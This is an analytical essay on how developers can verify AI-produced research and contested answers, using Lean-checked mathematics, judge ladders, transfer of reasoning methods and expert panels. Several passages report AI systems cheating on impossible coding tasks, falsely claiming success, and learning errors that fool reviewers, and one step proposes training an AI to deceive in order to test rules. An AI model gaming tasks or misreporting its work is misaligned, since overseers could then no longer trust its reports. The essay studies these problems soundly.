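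Their main reason is optimisation pressure. Suppose 50 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle. A reviewer who catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones finds 50 in all. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are subtle, so a second reviewer with the same skills catches only 9. Human authors face reviewers too, but training on human feedback repeats this selection across thousands of answers and adjusts the model each time.

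AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An AI agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals that the model is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may never check for it.

Copies of one model share their weights and training, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate human teams. AI agents can also produce research much faster than people, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. Some arguments may use concepts that no human can follow, in which case reviewers can't find the errors. Bowkis and colleagues add that a flaw spreads further once agents also design the measures of success, because every later project that optimises for a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

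Bowkis and colleagues make these arguments without measuring whether error rates differ between reviewed papers written by people and those written by AI systems, and they accept that many of today's AI errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on 29%. But researchers could recognise those false claims at once because they knew the tasks were impossible. Unfamiliar mistakes could even be an advantage, since reviewers don't make the same ones and can add each new kind to a checklist. The argument about optimisation pressure is harder to answer because it follows from how the training works.

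Undetected errors do less harm in a field where later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues think physics progressed this way despite many bad individual judgements. Repeated testing works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence. In AI safety, they argue, it could fail disastrously, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

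A wrong answer to Newcomb's problem is much less dangerous, but no later event will expose it either.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

Proofs too long for experts to certify are an old problem in mathematics. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees couldn't certify the proof as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

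Proof assistants such as Lean check a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean doesn't approve a step because it sounds right, so it should approve very few invalid proofs. If it approved one in 10,000 of them, a proof that started with a 50% chance of being valid would have a 99.99% chance after passing.

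A large collection of AI-written mathematics shows how much difference this makes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some results without a formal proof could contain errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts some Lean code with about 45% of the 722 manuscripts.

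The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the proofs Lean hasn't checked, which make up more than half of the total.

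A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that every whole number of a certain kind is prime, but the formal version accidentally applies only to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it that doesn't establish the original claim.

Lean code doesn't always match the paper it accompanies. In a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the blogger counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, though OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's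 earlier result on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, doesn't match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a real solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

The checker can have faults too. Xena mentions a bug in Lean's logic and recommends several tests for AI-written code that nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's collection. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't studied the proofs himself. Most readers will also come to believe them on authority. But anyone can run the program again or compare the formal statement with the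 paper, and these checks don't depend on whether anyone finds the proof convincing.

Lean could even check arguments about Newcomb's problem. One formal proof might derive two-boxing from the principle that you should do what causes the best outcome, and another might derive one-boxing from the principle that you should do what you would be happiest to learn you had done. Lean would accept both proofs, which would certify that each principle leads to its choice, but the experts disagree about which principle to accept.

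### Judges who train their successors

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog observes that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a widely admired moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to match him. The post therefore proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to build systems that reason somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own conclusions.

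If this worked, a developer could get beyond the limits of the original annotators. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that AI systems could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that even if they don't find them, they will probably come closer than people do.

The proposal depends on how much easier it is to recognize a good answer than to produce one, and mathematics gives some reason to doubt that the gap is large. OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. The manuscripts released in October took an average of about three hours of computing each at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Yet a mathematician writing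 in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. In these cases, judging the work was at least as hard as producing it. Philosophy also has no program like Lean that could check an argument when human judges cannot.

Good philosophy can also reach false conclusions. Readers can admire Parfit's distinctions and care with objections while rejecting his views. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder could lead to either. Bentham's Bulldog replies that someone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may likewise reveal which moral theories are true. But biologists also had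 fossils, breeding experiments and eventually DNA, which could have contradicted the theory however competent its supporters seemed.

Critics on online forums raise a related objection to training AI systems to produce plausible philosophy. People who start out confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies very plausible, depending on what they read first and who teaches them. A series of AI systems that starts with the judgments of analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, could end up with a different philosophy from one that starts with those of Jacques Derrida's followers. Each group might find its final system brilliant, but optimising for plausibility gives little assurance that either system's philosophy is true.

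Errors can also build up from one generation to the next, as they do over the steps of a long argument. Strong models in the weak-to-strong experiments corrected some of their supervisors' errors, but researchers could tell these corrections from new mistakes only because they already had the correct answers.

The forum critics suggest keeping plausibility out of the training objective and using it only to detect errors. This could help because the mistakes of a model that wasn't trained to please the judges haven't been selected to fool them, so the approval rate for incorrect answers may stay near 30% instead of rising towards 90%. However, the developer would then need another way to train a good philosopher, and another reason to think the training had worked.

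### Methods with a record on checkable questions

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a source for that reason. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and research organisation, Shulman suggests testing ways of reasoning on questions with known answers and then applying the best ones to questions without them. The proposal has several steps:

1. Write down different sets of rules for reasoning. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same evidence if it favoured the other side.
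2. Build AI systems that follow each set.
3. Compare how well they answer questions whose answers people can find out.
4. Choose the most successful set, preferring a short one, because a very long set of rules could simply contain the answers.
5. Train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and check that the rules stop it.
6. Apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

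Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI systems to reason well about philosophy. In the post's version, the systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions or simplicity, and they would be tested on mathematics, physical science and forecasting.

We can already measure how well some rules of reasoning work. According to Shulman, about half of the studies in prestigious scientific journals may replicate, meaning that researchers who repeat them get the same result. Some journals now accept or reject a study before its results are known, and those studies have replicated about as often as they should. So we have evidence that this rule works, as well as a good argument for it.

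Transfer to an uncheckable case can also be sound. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we know stars still exist after they recede beyond the edge of the visible universe, although nobody can check. We are confident because physics works on the stars we can see and explains why the edge makes no difference to whether a star exists. The edge depends only on where we are and how far light has had time to travel.

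The transfer to philosophy lacks that explanation. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success on checkable questions may mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but replies that the plan still gets us about as close to assurance as we can get. A developer could also study the differences between the two kinds of question and adjust for them, or test the rules on philosophical questions that nearly everyone regards as settled. But that test would use philosophers' agreement as the answer key, which brings back the original problem.

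Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in AI safety. A developer might want an AI system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, and train it on the easier task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the system will only learn to predict their results. Nobody can directly measure how well the skill transfers to the harder task without being able to judge performance on that task.

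Let t be the chance that a method's record carries over to a contested question. If the method is right 90% of the time on checkable questions, and no better than a coin toss when its record doesn't carry over, its answer to a question with two possible answers is correct with probability

0.9 × t + 0.5 × (1 − t)

If t is 50%, the result is 70%, and if t is 10%, it is only 54%. Raising the method's accuracy on checkable questions from 90% to 99% would add less than one percentage point when t is 10%. The value of t matters more, and adding ordinary checkable questions does little to help estimate it.

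We could learn more by testing AI systems on hard questions that later evidence has settled. Shulman asks whether a system given only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. That would be an impressive test of conceptual reasoning, but there are few independent cases like it. Shulman notes that training a system on the answers about quantum mechanics would also reveal part of the answer about nuclear weapons.

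One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem recommend the same act in nearly all ordinary decisions, so their records there are the same, and they disagree about how to score the exceptions. Shulman's method therefore can't compare the two decision theories on results that both camps accept, though it could still show whether a system handles evidence and arguments well in general.

### Whether truths about values fit together

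Transfer may be harder still for questions about values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that language models can overcome gaps and errors in their training data because "all the true things are connected in the world", while lies don't fit. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks whether this idea holds for every subject.

The idea is that truths are consistent, meaning they don't contradict one another, and cohesive, meaning we can infer some of them from others. Suppose a model's training data gives the wrong birth year for a scientist. The year will look odd next to the dates of the scientist's degree, marriage and first paper, and a model that knows those dates may be able to correct it.

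Queloz argues that questions about what we ought to do often lack this structure, because there are many values, which conflict and share no common measure. For example, knowing everything about the value of autonomy wouldn't tell us how far to press someone who wants to die and refuses help. If Queloz is right, a model can't infer the missing answer from surrounding truths as it could infer a birth year, and consistency tests won't expose a wrong answer. Queloz concludes that people are indispensable in deciding what to do.

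Many philosophers would dispute this. Utilitarians think that one principle connects all moral truths and that apparent conflicts come from our confusion. The objection is also weaker for contested questions that don't depend on values. It may still apply to Newcomb's problem if causing a good result and receiving good news are separate standards of rational choice with no deeper connection. Part of the experts' disagreement is about whether this is true, so a developer can't assume that Amodei's picture holds there.

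### When different methods agree

Each of these proposals has weaknesses, but Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several at once and trusting them where they agree. If very different approaches give similar answers, that is evidence that they are tracking the truth.

Agreement between methods is often good evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose three methods each have a 70% chance of being correct, make independent errors, and all choose A over B. If A and B started out equally likely, A has a 93% chance of being correct. If all three methods got their answer from one source, A has only a 70% chance, because two of them added no evidence.

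Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer when there are many possible wrong answers, as with the simulated experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts. Suppose each method is right only 30% of the time, but there are ten equally likely answers and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. If three independent methods agree, their answer has an 86% chance of being correct. With only two possible answers, as in our panel's vote, the chance would be 7%.

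It is also hard to get independent judgments from AI systems. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same philosophy, and many have also learned from similar human preferences. If they all recommend two boxes, they may be repeating the majority view among decision theorists. A better test would be to remove everything written about Newcomb's problem from a model's training data, then describe the problem to it and see which argument it favors. This would be expensive, and the model could still learn the same habits of thought from other human writing. But if it reached the same conclusion by its own argument, that would be better evidence than further agreement among models trained on the literature.

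### What a developer may claim

The feedback supports a more limited claim than "expert-verified" as long as the developer reports who approved the answer, what they were judging, how they disagreed, how they did on checkable cases, and what nobody has verified.

The checkable cases should resemble the contested question as closely as possible. The developer should repeat the test after every round of training, because approval rates measured on an earlier model don't show how often people approve the current model's mistakes. The developer should also report any reasoning that several experts share.

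For our panel, with invented results for the checkable cases, the developer's statement might read:

We asked ten decision theorists which of two answers to Newcomb's problem was better reasoned. We chose them from people who have published on the subject, so they may not represent the whole field. Seven preferred the argument for taking both boxes, and three preferred the argument for taking one. Five of the seven relied on the same principle, which the three who preferred taking one box reject. The same experts also judged 60 of the trained model's answers to related questions that a calculation can settle, such as how much money each choice wins on average. They approved 27 of the 30 correct answers and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones, but we don't know whether they are equally reliable about which choice is rational. We have checked that the model describes the boxes and payoffs correctly.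 Nobody has verified which choice is rational, and we know of no test that could, so the model explains both arguments and reports how the experts voted.
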